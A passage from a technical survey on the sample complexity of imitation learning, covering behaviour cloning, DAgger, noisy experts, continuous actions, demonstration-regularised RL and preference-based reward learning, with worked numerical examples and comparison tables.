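Two policies can have the same value and still behave very differently. If two replies work equally well and the expert alternates between them, a clone that always gives the first reply loses no reward. But a KL penalty towards this clone would be infinite for any policy that sometimes gives the second reply. That would be a serious problem if the second reply turned out in later training to work better for some customers.

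*Demonstration-Regularized RL* rules this out with a bound of order SAH/N on the KL divergence of the expert from the clone, summed along the expert's trajectories. When the clone is the reference policy, a policy that imitates the expert exactly therefore incurs a penalty of only about β · SAH/N.

To get this guarantee, the clone adds one to every count. If the demonstrations visit a state m times and the expert takes action a on m(a) of those visits, the clone takes that action with probability

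(m(a) + 1) / (m + A).

Suppose a state appears eight times in the transcripts, and the expert asks a question five times, offers a fix three times and never hands over. The clone then asks a question with probability 6/11, offers a fix with probability 4/11 and hands over with probability 1/11. Plain frequencies would give the handover a probability of zero, so the divergence would be infinite if the expert ever handed over in that state.

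The rate reflects the number of probabilities the learner has to estimate. When the learner estimates a distribution over A actions from m observations, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the estimate is about (A−1)/(2m) for large m. If the expert reaches a state at some step with probability q, then m is about Nq, but the resulting error affects only a fraction q of episodes. The two factors of q cancel, so each combination of state and step adds about (A−1)/(2N), whether it is common or rare. The total over all SH combinations is about SH(A−1)/(2N).

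The same paper proves a lower bound of HSA/(128 · N · ln(e²/γ)), where γ is the smallest probability that any policy in the class gives to an action. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to constants and logarithms. But with S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5, the lower bound applies only above about 757,000 demonstrations.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the loss by H√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence. Since the divergence is of order SAH/N, the loss is of order √(SAH³/N), and reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of SAH³/ε² demonstrations. In the example, that is 500,000, the same as the benchmark for trial and error. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* calls this counter-intuitive, because watching an expert should be quicker than exploring.

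These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a lot here. With 500,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the full theorem guarantees only that the divergence is at most 1.43. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 4.2 on the loss, out of a possible 5.

For a deterministic expert, the same approach gives a loss of order SAH²/N, a factor of A worse than the best rate. The extra factor arises because adding one to every count gives some probability to actions the expert never takes. With four actions, if the expert makes the same choice in all nine observations, the clone still takes a different action 23 per cent of the time.

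### How much of the gap is necessary?

The table compares the rates for S = 10, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The figures are numbers of demonstrations and omit constants and all logarithms except ln A.

| Expert | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | SH²/ε = 2,500 | SH²/ε = 2,500 |
| Deterministic, known transitions | SH^(3/2)/ε = 1,118 | SH/ε = 500 |
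| Deterministic, one rule for all steps | SH ln A/ε = 693 | SH/ε = 500 |
| Stochastic, from the KL guarantee | SAH³/ε² = 500,000 | H²/ε² = 2,500 |

The KL guarantee needs 200 times as many demonstrations from a stochastic expert as a deterministic expert requires. At this target error, no known lower bound shows that any of that increase is necessary. The stochastic and deterministic lower bounds are equal here because 1/ε and S are both 10, but the stochastic bound is higher at smaller errors. At ε = 0.01, a deterministic expert requires 25,000 demonstrations and a stochastic one at least 250,000, while the KL guarantee needs 50 million. In general, an increase by a factor of 1/(Sε) is necessary once ε is below 1/S. The remaining factor of SAH, again 200 in this example, has not been proved necessary.

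A rough calculation suggests that most of the unproved factor is unnecessary if the learner only has to match the expert's value. Suppose a tabular clone copies the action frequencies observed in N demonstrations. A state that the expert visits with probability q at some step has about Nq observations, so the clone's average action value there has an error with variance v/(Nq), where v is the variance of the action's value under the expert's policy. This error affects a fraction q of episodes, so it adds q² · v/(Nq) = qv/N to the variance of the clone's value. Summing over all states and steps gives σ²/N, where σ is at most H/2 because the total reward lies between 0 and H. With 2,500 demonstrations and H = 5, the clone's value therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. This estimate does not depend on the number of actions, and it depends on S only through the states that the demonstrations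 miss.

The calculation ignores how errors at different steps interact, so it is not a proof. It also assumes a single reward function, fixed before anyone collects the demonstrations. The KL guarantee covers every reward function at once, including one that someone chooses after seeing the clone. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives a lower bound showing that the factor of SAH is necessary for closeness in KL divergence itself.

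## When do noise, interaction or continuous actions change that number?

The counts so far apply when the learner gets a fixed set of transcripts, the expert meant every action in them, and each action is chosen from a few options. Letting the learner ask questions barely reduces the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case, but noisy experts or continuous actions can make that number grow exponentially with the length of the task.

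### Asking the expert during training

A clone does badly in states that no transcript contains, so the natural remedy is to ask the expert about those states. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, does this in rounds. The learner runs its current policy for an episode, the expert labels each state visited with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. If the internet assistant proposes a fix too early, a support worker provides the right next reply, and the assistant learns how to recover.

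DAgger's guarantee depends on μ, the most value that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. After N episodes, the loss is at most of order μH · log|Π|/N. The sharper bound for cloning from Foster and colleagues has the same single factor of H without requiring μ to be small, which removes the factor-of-H advantage that DAgger seemed to have when μ is about 1.

Their lower bound of order H/N also applies to learners that can query the expert. The environment picks where each episode starts in their hard problem, so a learner running its own episodes sees the rare starting state no more often than the expert did. A mistake in this problem loses as little reward as it reasonably can, with μ = 1.

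Episodes may be easy to collect, though, while expert time is scarce. If we count only the episodes in which the learner asks the expert, that problem becomes easy, because the learner can wait for the rare state and ask once. In an appendix, Foster and colleagues construct a problem where this strategy fails. It has m equally likely starting states, and each episode stays in the state where it began. The expert takes the same action everywhere, except possibly in one state. A learner that asks in fewer than m/56 episodes on average will usually miss the exception, and its worst-case expected loss is at least H/(8m). Cloning from m demonstrations guarantees a loss of at most order H · log(m)/m here, since there are m + 1 candidate policies. Asking can therefore improve on cloning's general guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor.

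For experts whose choices vary, the lower bound of order H/√N also applies to learners that can query the expert. Both these learners and cloning do better when individual mistakes do little harm. If no single action changes the value by more than a constant in either direction, cloning needs order H · log|Π|/ε² demonstrations instead of H² · log|Π|/ε².

### Where asking does help

These lower bounds rule out an improvement that holds for every policy class, but asking the expert can still help with some. It helps most clearly when the expert follows a separate rule at each step. DAgger can then learn each rule separately, which lets Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order μ · log|Π|/N for a version that uses the logarithmic loss. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 5, ε = 0.1 and μ = 1, cloning needs about 3,470 demonstrations and DAgger about 690 episodes. In the hard tabular problem of Rajaraman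 and colleagues, one wrong action loses the reward for the rest of the episode, so μ is about H and asking gives no improvement.

Asking the expert can also spare the learner from copying behaviour that is complicated but unimportant. Suppose there are 1,000 possible opening replies, of which 500 work, and the expert picks one of those at random. After a bad opening, only one reply rescues the conversation. The expert never needs that reply, so no transcript shows it. A learner that opens at random and asks the expert what to do next finds that reply within five episodes with 95 per cent probability. Learning the set of good openings from transcripts takes on the order of 1,000 demonstrations.

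The lower bound in this example covers only learners that must return a policy from the class, meaning one that mixes evenly over 500 openings. Without that restriction, a learner could repeat the first opening it saw and lose nothing. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated example would remove the restriction. They also give a similar example in which the expert reports how much value each alternative would lose, which helps only a learner that chooses which states to visit.

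In the paper's last example, a learner can identify which of two policies the expert follows by deliberately visiting a state that the expert never enters. The number of episodes this takes depends only on the permitted failure probability. DAgger never visits that state because neither candidate policy does, so its loss remains of order H/N.

### An expert who slips

Suppose that at each step, a random slip replaces the expert's intended action with probability η. The goal is to match the intended policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* compares learning from transcripts of such an expert with learning from the expert's labels on states the learner reaches. Developers use the second approach in on-policy distillation, where a student language model writes text and a teacher model scores each token.

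In a transcript, a slip also changes everything that follows. If a support worker slips on one turn in ten, 53 per cent of six-turn conversations are free of slips, but only 0.18 per cent of sixty-turn ones. If the learner needs to see a state that can only be reached without a slip, nearly all the long transcripts are useless. The paper proves that the number of demonstrations must grow roughly as (1−η)^(−H) in the worst case, even if the expert is otherwise deterministic and the learner knows the exact distribution of slips.

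A labeling error does less harm because it spoils only one data point. The learner's own actions determine which states it visits, so the error doesn't affect the rest of the episode.

The paper's algorithm, NAIL, starts with equal weight on every candidate policy. In each round, it runs the weighted mixture for one episode and gets a noisy label for every state. It computes the likelihood of those labels under each candidate, accounting for the noise, and multiplies the candidate's weight by that likelihood raised to the power 1/H. At the end, it returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

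In this paper, error is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of the learner and the clean expert. NAIL needs at most order H² · log|Π| / ((1−η)²ε²) rounds to reduce the expected error to ε. For some stochastic experts, every algorithm needs at least order ηH / ((1−η)²ε²) rounds. The table shows the factors that multiply 1/ε² when η = 0.1, without constants or log|Π|.

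| Horizon | Enough from transcripts | Enough for NAIL | Necessary with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.8 | 44 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 6,200 | 4,400 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 16 billion | 49,000 | 25 |

At this noise level, NAIL has the better guarantee only for tasks longer than about 55 steps. Without noise, its sample bound still grows as H²/ε², whereas ordinary cloning needs only log|Π|/ε demonstrations to reach the same distance.

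A short calculation shows where the factor of H in the lower bound comes from. Suppose the clean expert either never takes some action or takes it with probability ε/H on each step. With clean labels, the learner can tell which is true after seeing the action once, which should happen within about 1/ε episodes. But if slips produce the same action 10 per cent of the time (η = 0.1), the learner has to detect a small increase in its frequency, from 10 per cent to 10.15 per cent when H = 60 and ε = 0.1. Over N episodes, the action appears about (1−η)εN extra times, while its count varies randomly by about √(ηHN). The two are equal when N is ηH/((1−η)²ε²), here about 740 episodes or 44,000 labels.

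Ignoring the log|Π| factor, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H/η. The paper also analyses a method that tests the candidate policies. The number of rounds it needs grows linearly with H, which matches the lower bound, but also linearly with |Π| rather than logarithmically. Nobody has shown whether an algorithm can be both linear in H and logarithmic in |Π|.

A small Hellinger distance is also a demanding target if the goal is reward. When the expert is stochastic and each step's reward is at most 1, a distance of ε allows a reward loss of up to about H√ε. For a fixed noise level, NAIL's guarantee therefore requires on the order of H⁶ · log|Π|/L⁴ rounds to reach a reward loss of L.

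The picture is much better for a deterministic expert, even if the learner doesn't know the noise. Suppose slips happen at most a fraction α of the time and never favour any one action with probability above ρ. The right label then appears with probability at least 1−α, and any particular wrong label with probability at most αρ. A second algorithm, NAILGUN, uses this margin and needs order

log|Π| / (ε · (1 − α(1+ρ))²)

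rounds, with no dependence on the horizon. With α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, the noise multiplies the number of rounds by only about 1.6. The lower bound has the same form with an extra factor of αρ, so the two match when α and ρ are constants.

In the paper's first experiment, small language models added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The expert was nearly perfect, but the researchers corrupted each token with probability 0.2, along with everything after the first error. At that rate, only one in a thousand runs of 31 tokens is clean. Two versions of NAIL trained by gradient descent reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions with the expert. Without noise, cloning learned fastest, as the theory predicts.

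In standard distillation the student samples each token at random, whereas in NAIL it always writes its most likely token. This difference probably matters a great deal in this task, because one random error by the student makes all the later labels useless.

The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher about four times the size of the student. The researchers created noise by making the teacher sample so randomly that its accuracy fell from 60 per cent to zero. Only one of the two NAIL versions learned anything from this teacher. With the ordinary teacher, all the online methods clearly beat cloning, and the noise model alone doesn't explain this gap. One possible reason is that the smaller student cannot represent the teacher's policy exactly, although the theory assumes it can.

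### Actions on a continuous scale

The argument that ruled out compounding error for discrete actions relies on the chance that the clone and the expert ever take different actions. It fails for continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor forces. A clone that estimates a steering angle to within a thousandth of a degree still almost never matches the expert exactly, so that chance is 1. Whether errors compound then depends on whether small differences between the clone and the expert stay small.

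Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that they can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. In their hard problems, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The average error on the expert's own states falls as a power of N. But if the learner returns a smooth policy whose randomness doesn't depend on the state, the extra cost when that policy runs is at least of order

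1.05^H × (error on the expert's states),

up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the error on the expert's states falls as 1/N, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 requires about 130 times as many demonstrations for the same performance, as long as the cost stays below the ceiling.

The cause is a correction that the demonstrations never show. For example, a machine might drift in two directions, north and east. The demonstrations show how the expert corrects northward drift, but not how it would correct eastward drift, because the machine never drifts east under the expert's control. Copying the northward correction also cancels a link between the two directions that would have stabilised one version of the machine. Eastward drift then evolves independently of northward drift.

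Two possible machines produce transcripts that look the same. Let a be the learner's response to one unit of eastward drift. In one instance of the construction, each step multiplies the drift by 1.5 + a on the first machine and by a − 0.875 on the second. These factors always differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives that absolute value on both machines, and an initial error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.5 after 50 steps. Setting a = −1.5 removes the drift immediately on the first machine but more than doubles its size at each step on the second.

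Doing nothing would keep both machines stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. A learner that knew the dynamics could solve the problem by considering only policies that are stable on the actual machine. Knowing the cost function doesn't help, because the lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the recorded data and returns a policy of this kind.

If the machine can be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a factor of 2^H for every policy and every algorithm that learns without further interaction, provided the number of dimensions is at least of order log H. For stable machines, more complicated policies might avoid the exponential growth. In simulations of the hard problem, ordinary cloning got worse at running the machine as its error on held-out data fell, and random actions beat every learned policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a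 time avoided the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such policies can succeed on the hard problems they constructed, but not that they succeed on all stable ones.

Better data can also prevent the growth. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction, plain cloning with a smooth policy multiplies the training error by a factor that grows only linearly with H, apart from a small term for the edges of the distribution. Random disturbances during data collection can produce this spread if the expert then shows how to correct them.

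### Rounding the actions

Many robot controllers built on language-model designs round each action to one of a finite set of values, so that the model can predict it like a word. The logarithmic loss then works again. Cao and Xie show that the number of demonstrations returns to the discrete rates, but the rounding error ε_q remains however much data the learner has. For a stochastic expert, the loss is at most of order

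H · √(log|Π|/N) + H² · ε_q.

This requires disturbances to die away along the expert's trajectories and every candidate policy to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the state changes the action probabilities only slightly. A slightly displaced clone then usually chooses the action it would have chosen on the expert's path, and the displacement dies away. Rounding displaces the state by about ε_q, so at each step the clone chooses differently with probability of order ε_q. Over H steps, the probability of a different choice is of order Hε_q, and such a choice can worsen performance by up to H.

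A deterministic policy generally can't be smooth in this sense, because even a tiny change in its action counts as a complete change in its probabilities. Cao and Xie use a weaker condition for deterministic experts that ignores small differences between actions. Rounding to evenly spaced bins can satisfy this condition, but a rounding scheme learned from data may not. In one of their examples, the average rounding error on the expert's data can be made arbitrarily small, yet the rounded policy still loses a constant fraction of the total reward, even with unlimited data.

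Their lower bounds are of order H(1/N + ε_q) for deterministic experts and H(1/√N + ε_q) for stochastic ones. They apply to methods that learn the rule for each step without data from later steps. The dependence on N matches the upper bounds, but the rounding term grows with H rather than with H², as it does in the general upper bound. Ignoring constants, keeping the rounding loss to 0.5 in a fifty-step task requires errors of at most 0.01 under the lower bound and 0.0002 under the upper bound, which would take fifty times as many bins for each motor.

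Cao and Xie close this gap by also learning a model of the transitions. The learner simulates a whole trajectory from the starting state, then carries out the simulated actions without checking the machine's actual state. The rounding term falls to Hε_q, and the policies no longer have to be smooth. However, the learner needs enough data to fit the transition model, and its guarantee has the slow rate even for a deterministic expert.

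### Practice without rewards

A learner may be able to practise in the environment even when nobody is available to label its states or score its results. Adversarial imitation uses this practice. It repeatedly searches for a reward function under which the learner scores much worse than the expert, then improves the learner's policy for that reward.

In the version that *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* analyses, the learner also keeps every transition model that fits its practice data reasonably well. In each round it picks the policy and model that together promise the highest value under the current reward. The analysis scales the total reward of an episode to at most 1 and gives these rates:

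| Data | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | σ_E² · log∣R∣ / ε² | σ_E² / ε² |
| Practice episodes | σ² · d · log∣P∣ / ε² | σ² · (log∣P∣)² · e^(−N) / ε² |

Here R and P are the sets of candidate rewards and transition models, d measures how often new data can still contradict the learner's predictions, and N is the number of demonstrations. σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward, and σ² is the corresponding variance for the relevant policies.

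Practice therefore replaces log|Π| in the cloning bound with log|R|, which helps when the goal is simpler than the behaviour. If the learner of the internet assistant's task knows only that some subset of the seven states earns reward, there are 128 possible subsets, so ln|R| is 4.9. By comparison, ln|Π| is 46 even when counting only deterministic policies with a separate rule for each turn.

The upper and lower bounds on practice match when d is of order log|P| and there are very few demonstrations, but learning can require more demonstrations than that. At ε = 0.1 and σ_E² = 1/4, the lower bound on demonstrations is about 25, ignoring constants. With that many demonstrations, the factor e^(−N) makes the lower bound on practice negligible. The match is therefore informative mainly when the expert's total reward hardly varies.

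Practice can also take many episodes for each demonstration it saves. For tabular problems with a deterministic expert, the same paper lists a 2023 result by Xu and colleagues that reaches the demonstration rate for known transitions, SH^(3/2)/ε, using order H³S²A/ε² practice episodes. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, on the usual scale of 1 per step, this reduces the demonstrations from 2,500 to 1,118 but takes 5 million episodes, or about 3,600 for each demonstration saved.

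Practice is the only option when the demonstrations show the expert's states but not its actions. For example, a log might record that a customer's connection recovered but not what the support worker said. Cloning can't use such a log because there are no actions to copy, but the learner can still practise until it reaches similar states. In 2025, Moulin and colleagues proved bounds for discounted linear MDPs with d features and effective horizon H. The number of demonstrations needed is known to be of order H²/ε² for rewards of a fixed scale. For the amount of practice, the upper bound is of order d³H^(9/2)/ε² and the lower bound is of order dH²/ε². A better algorithm could therefore reduce the practice needed by at most a factor of d²H^(5/2), ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features and an effective horizon of ten, that factor is about 32,000.

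## How much trial and error do demonstrations save?

A learner that receives rewards can copy what the demonstrations show and learn the rest by trial and error, a combination that is common in robotics. Some methods add the demonstrations to the learner's store of past experience, and others infer an extra reward from them. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* analyses a third approach, which trains a policy to imitate the expert and then penalises the learner for departing from that policy.

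The learner first receives N demonstrations without rewards. It then plays episodes with rewards until it can identify a policy whose unpenalised reward is within ε of the best. With no demonstrations, this takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, the benchmark for online learning. The question is how quickly the number of episodes falls as N grows.

### Learning close to a clone

The add-one clone from the section on imitation becomes the reference policy. A solver for the regularised problem, such as UCBVI-Ent+, then finds a good policy under a KL penalty of strength β, and the learner returns that policy as its answer to the original problem. Its loss of ordinary reward is at most

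expert's loss + solver's error + β · KL(expert ‖ clone),

where the divergence is summed along the expert's trajectories.

To prove this, write L(π) for the reward of a policy π minus its penalty. The expert's reward is L(expert) + β · KL(expert ‖ clone). The learner's reward is at least L(learner), because a penalty is never negative. The expert's reward therefore exceeds the learner's by at most

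L(expert) − L(learner) + β · KL(expert ‖ clone).

The expert's L is no higher than the best possible L, and the learner's L falls short of the best by at most the solver's error. So L(expert) − L(learner) is at most the solver's error, and adding the expert's loss gives the bound.

Suppose a task consists of one choice between two replies, and the expert picks the better one in all 98 demonstrations. The clone picks it with probability 99/100, so the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. To keep the last term of the bound below 0.01, β can be as large as about 1. If the reference policy chose between the replies at random, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and β could be no more than about 0.014. The demonstrations therefore allow a penalty about 69 times as strong, so a solver with the fast rate 1/(βε) needs about 1/69 as many episodes.

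Over H steps, a uniform reference policy would require β to be about ε/(H log A), as noted earlier. With a clone, the divergence is of order SAH/N, so β can be of order

Nε/(SAH),

which grows with the number of demonstrations. Substituting this into the rate for UCBVI-Ent+, H⁵S²A/(βε), gives

H⁶S³A²/(Nε²)

episodes, provided the expert is itself within ε/2 of the best policy. A slow-rate solver would gain nothing from the demonstrations. UCBVI-Ent, for example, has a guarantee of H³SA/ε² episodes whatever β is, so a stronger penalty doesn't reduce it.

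In a linear MDP with d features, the divergence is of order dH/N and the solver needs H⁵d²/(βε) episodes, which gives H⁶d³/(Nε²). This result assumes that the expert's log action probabilities are linear in the features, up to a constant in each state. The assumption rules out a deterministic expert but allows the best policy under a weak entropy penalty, which loses little reward. The final rate omits a term of order AH/N from the cloning bound, and this term matters when the number of actions A is much larger than d.

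A poor expert weakens the guarantee because the bound includes the expert's full loss. A weaker penalty can prevent this. The proof still works with the best policy in the expert's place, and because the add-one clone gives every action a probability of at least 1/(N + A), the best policy's divergence from the clone is at most H ln(N + A). That is about 54 for H = 5 and 50,000 demonstrations. Setting β to about ε/54 makes the guarantee independent of the expert's quality, but it also eliminates the saving in trial and error.

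### The saving starts late

The new rate is lower than the benchmark only when the number of demonstrations, N, exceeds H³S²A, regardless of the target error ε. For S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5, that threshold is 50,000 demonstrations. With that many demonstrations and ε = 0.1, both rates give 500,000 episodes.

By then, trial and error can change the cloned policy very little. At ε = 0.1, the formula sets β to 25, while the greatest possible total reward is 5. Two actions in a state can therefore differ in value by at most 5, so the best penalised policy changes their relative probabilities by a factor of at most e^(5/25), or about 1.22.

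If the expert is deterministic, imitation alone reaches an error of 0.1 with about SH²/ε = 2,500 demonstrations, a twentieth of the 50,000 threshold. With 50,000 demonstrations, its expected loss is of order 0.005.

For a stochastic expert, the comparison depends on which guarantee the learner uses. Under the KL guarantee of *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, imitation from 50,000 demonstrations still has an error of about 0.32, so episodes with rewards are useful, and they are much more useful at smaller errors. At ε = 0.01, imitation alone would need 50 million demonstrations and trial and error alone would need 50 million episodes, while the combined method needs about 1.6 million of each. If the number of demonstrations, N, is chosen to minimise the total number of demonstrations and episodes, that total grows only as 1/ε.

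However, Rajaraman and colleagues bound the clone's average loss by order SH² log N/N even for a stochastic expert. At 50,000 demonstrations this is about 0.054, below the target of 0.1. An individual clone could still lose much more than the average, but a learner that sees rewards can guard against this by splitting the demonstrations into five groups, training a clone on each, trying all five and keeping the best. By Markov's inequality, each clone has at least an even chance of losing no more than twice the average, so at least one of the five does so with probability 97 per cent. Testing the clones takes relatively few episodes, because estimating a policy's value to within ε takes order H²/ε² episodes, however many states and actions there are.

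If we ignore constants and logarithms, this simple method needs about 2,500 demonstrations and 2,500 episodes in the example with ε = 0.1. The method assumes a good expert, since the factor of two also applies to the expert's own loss. By these rates, the penalised method needs less data in total only when ε is below about 0.0008.

The constants in the proofs make the penalised method look even worse. At 50,000 demonstrations and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the full cloning theorem guarantees only that the divergence is at most 10.7. A uniform policy never has a divergence above H ln A, which is 6.9 here. The theorem guarantees that the clone is a better reference than random choice only from about 83,000 demonstrations. Real clones are far closer to their experts than the theorem guarantees, so these figures reflect a weak guarantee and are little evidence against the method.

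### A better solver would lower the threshold

The threshold H³S²A is the product of SAH, which comes from cloning, and H²S, which comes from the solver. In the example, the two factors are 200 and 250. The cloning factor can't shrink much, because the bound on the divergence is tight up to logarithms. The solver's factor is the ratio of the guarantee for UCBVI-Ent+ to H³SA/(βε), the candidate for the true online rate from the earlier discussion of best-policy identification. Tiapkin and colleagues conjectured an even lower rate, H²SA/(βε).

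The table shows what each rate would imply for the same problem, with 1,000 demonstrations and ε = 0.1.

| Solver's rate | Episodes with N demonstrations | Saving starts at N = | Episodes at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H³SA/ε² (UCBVI-Ent) | H³SA/ε² | never | 500,000 |
| H⁸S⁴A/(βε) (RL-Explore-Ent) | H⁹S⁵A²/(Nε²) | 625 million | 312 billion |
| H⁵S²A/(βε) (UCBVI-Ent+) | H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) | 50,000 | 25 million |
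| H³SA/(βε) (candidate) | H⁴S²A²/(Nε²) | 200 | 100,000 |
| H²SA/(βε) (conjecture) | H³S²A²/(Nε²) | 40 | 20,000 |

If either of the last two rates held, a few hundred demonstrations would noticeably reduce trial and error. In the third row, a learner with 1,000 demonstrations would do better to ignore them and use an ordinary algorithm.

With a generative model, the better solver already exists. Let D be the divergence of a near-optimal policy from the reference, summed along its discounted trajectories. The key inequality also holds in the discounted setting, so β can be about ε/D. Substituting this into the rate Liu proved, KH³/(βε), gives KH³D/ε² transitions. The benchmark is KH³/ε², so the saving begins once D falls below 1, and D = 0.01 reduces the number of transitions a hundredfold. The late start in the online case is therefore probably due to the analysis of exploration rather than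 the idea of learning close to a clone.

### Is a saving of 1/N the best possible?

There appears to be no published lower bound for learners that have both demonstrations and rewards. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* and *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) give lower bounds for learners that practise without seeing rewards, but these don't apply here, because a learner that sees rewards can learn without demonstrations.

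Research on hybrid reinforcement learning, which combines recorded data with new episodes, comes closer. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) cites a 2021 proof that knowing the policy that produced the records doesn't improve online exploration in the worst case, if the learner can assume only that the records cover the best policy. Coverage is a much weaker condition than expertise, so the proof doesn't show that demonstrations are useless. A policy that plays perfectly in half its episodes and badly in the rest covers the best policy with C = 2. The best policy's divergence from it can be as large as ln 2, or 0.69, so even an ideal solver would save only about 30 per cent.

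The same literature also has positive results. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* studies whether hybrid learning can beat both purely offline and purely online learning in finite MDPs. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (2024) gives one algorithm that is never worse than the optimal offline rate and another that is never worse than the optimal online rate. Both can improve on these rates, whatever the quality of the recorded policy. These results are upper bounds, so they don't rule out larger savings from demonstrations.

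A rough calculation suggests that 1/N is the right saving when the expert is deterministic and optimal. Suppose each of S rare states comes up with probability 1/N at each step in the first half of an episode. In a rare state, the learner picks one of A actions, and success brings a reward on every remaining step. One action, which the expert always chooses, succeeds with probability 1/2 + x, and the others succeed with probability 1/2.

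As in the hard problem for imitation, the demonstrations miss about 37 per cent of the combinations of rare state and step. Not knowing the right action in any of the missed combinations costs about (SH/N) · Hx in total, and setting this equal to ε gives x = Nε/(SH²). Finding the best of A actions by trial takes order A/x² visits, and each combination comes up only once in N episodes. The learner therefore needs about

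N · A/x² = H⁴S²A/(Nε²)

episodes. The argument works when N lies between about SH and SH²/ε. With fewer demonstrations the rare states wouldn't be rare, and with more, x would be too large to be part of a probability.

A simple method seems to achieve the same rate. The learner copies the expert until it reaches a state that no demonstration contains, then learns from rewards. Let p be the fraction of episodes that reach such a state, which is at most of order SH/N. Mistakes there affect only those episodes, so the learner can tolerate an error of ε/p in them. By the benchmark, this takes H³SA · p²/ε² of those episodes, or H³SA · p/ε² episodes in total. With p = SH/N, the total is again H⁴S²A/(Nε²).

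| Demonstrations | Episodes by this calculation | Episodes guaranteed with UCBVI-Ent+ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500,000 | 500 million |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 25 million |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 10 million |

The saving would start at SH demonstrations, here 50, and continue until about 2,500, when imitation alone is enough. The guarantee for the penalised method is higher by a factor of H²SA, or 1,000 here. With the candidate solver, it would be higher by only a factor of A. The conjectured solver would need fewer episodes than the calculation allows whenever A is smaller than H, which is another sign that the conjectured rate is too low when transitions differ from step to step.

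Both halves of the calculation leave out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, so neither is a proof. The lower bound still holds if the expert might be stochastic, since a deterministic expert is a special case. The matching method works only for a deterministic expert, because seeing a stochastic expert act once in a state doesn't reveal its policy there.

Outside finite tables, expert help can save far more than a factor of N. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL* (2022) assumes only that the best policy's value is a linear function of d known features. Under this assumption, learning from rewards alone can take exponentially many samples, even with a generative model. The paper's algorithm, DELPHI, can return to earlier states and ask the expert what to do there. It needs on the order of d such queries and a number of exploratory samples polynomial in d, H, A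 and 1/ε. The paper also proves that on the order of d queries are necessary if only the expert's policy, and not the value function, is known to be linear.

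## How many comparisons does a one-step choice need?

Choosing a language model's reply to a prompt is a one-step problem in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. The learner sees only which of two replies a person preferred, so each data point is one comparison.

### From votes to rewards

Suppose annotators compare two replies to the same complaint 100 times and choose the first reply 60 times. If the first reply's reward is higher by Δ, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a probability σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) of winning each comparison. Maximum likelihood picks the Δ that makes the observed votes most probable. That value satisfies σ(Δ) = 0.6, so the estimated gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41. With many prompts and replies, the learner minimises the sum over all comparisons of

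−ln σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ),

where x is the prompt.

Rewards enter this sum only as differences, so the votes can't determine a constant added to the rewards of all replies to one prompt. This constant doesn't affect the best penalised policy, because it also cancels in that policy's formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, uses this cancellation to skip the reward model. It replaces r in the sum with β ln(π/π_ref) and fits the policy π directly to the votes.

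The choice of pairs matters too. If annotators have compared reply A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, there is no way to tell from the votes whether A is better than C. Comparisons across the two pairs, such as B with C, connect all four replies. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the model implies that A beats C 69 per cent of the time.

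After n comparisons of two replies, the estimated gap between them has a variance of about 1/(n · p(1−p)), where p is the chance that the first one wins. For nearly equal replies this is 4/n. With a KL penalty of weight β, the expected loss is at most about 1/(2βn), so a loss of 0.001 with β = 0.1 takes about 5,000 comparisons. Without a penalty it takes about 116,000. The same targets earlier required equal total numbers of numerical ratings with noise of variance 1, so when two replies are close, a comparison gives about as much information as one such rating.

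### Many replies, no penalty

Real prompts have too many possible replies to compare every pair, so the learner has to generalise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and reply, such as the inputs to a language model's last layer. If the range of rewards is fixed, the maximum-likelihood weights estimated from n comparisons have an error of order √(d/n) in the directions that the comparisons cover.

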